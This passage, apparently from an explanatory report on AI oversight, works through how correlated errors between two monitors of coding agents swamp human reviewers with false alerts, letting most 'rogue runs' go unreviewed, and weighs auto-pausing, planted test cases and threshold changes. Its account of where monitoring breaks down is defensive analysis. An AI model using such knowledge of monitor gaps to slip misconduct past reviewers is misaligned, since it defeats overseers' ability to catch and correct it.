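The table applies two correlations from Kohli's test, the average (0.39) and the lowest (0.16), to both misses and false alarms. Its last row replaces the second monitor with an independent one that flags 5% of harmless runs instead of 1%. When there are too many alerts to read, the reviewers read 200 chosen at random.

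| Second monitor | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | Reviewers needed to read all | Rogue runs missed with ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81 | 100 | 45% | 10 | 27 |
| Correlation of 0.16 | 82 | 1,684 | 4.7% | 89 | 92 |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 85 | 3,961 | 2.1% | 203 | 96 |
| Independent, 5% false alarms | 81 | 500 | 14% | 30 | 75 |

Even the smaller correlation multiplies the false alerts by 17. Correct alerts rise slightly, because the monitors also agree more often on rogue runs. But the reviewers can read only about a ninth of the alerts, so they find eight rogue runs instead of 73.

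The last row shows the value of independent evidence. The second monitor there raises five times as many false alarms as the more accurate monitor with a correlation of 0.16, but because it raises them for unrelated reasons, it produces less than a third as many false alerts. A developer choosing a second monitor should therefore test it on the harmless runs that the first one flags, since its false-alarm rate on ordinary runs can be very misleading.

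Pausing every flagged run would prevent some of the harm, but it wouldn't give the reviewers more time. With a correlation of 0.16, the monitors would pause 1,766 runs a day and the reviewers would clear 200. After a week, about 11,000 runs would be waiting, and most of them would be effectively shut down. The reviewers could do better by reading the highest-scoring alerts first, and the developer could raise the threshold until the queue stopped growing, though the monitors would then miss more.

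Reviewers would have to fit planted cases into the same schedule. If the monitors' errors were independent, 20 planted cases a day would leave time for 180 of the 181 real alerts. If the errors overlapped, those 20 cases would raise the share of rogue runs among the cases reviewers read from about 5% to 14%. That might help reviewers stay alert, but it would leave them less time for a queue they already couldn't finish.

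OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents produced far fewer alerts than this example. IT Brief UK reports about 1,000 moderate alerts over five months, or roughly seven a day. If the system handled 20 million runs and one in 10,000 was rogue, there would have been 2,000 rogue runs, and the system must have missed at least half of them or rated them below moderate. Serious misconduct may instead have been much rarer than in this example.

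The best response to an alert would also change if misconduct suddenly became more common. Suppose a faulty new model increases the number of rogue runs from 100 to 1,000 a day. Independent monitors would raise about 910 alerts, 89% of them correct, but the ten reviewers could read only 200. Automatically pausing every flagged run that day would stop 810 rogue runs and about 100 harmless ones.
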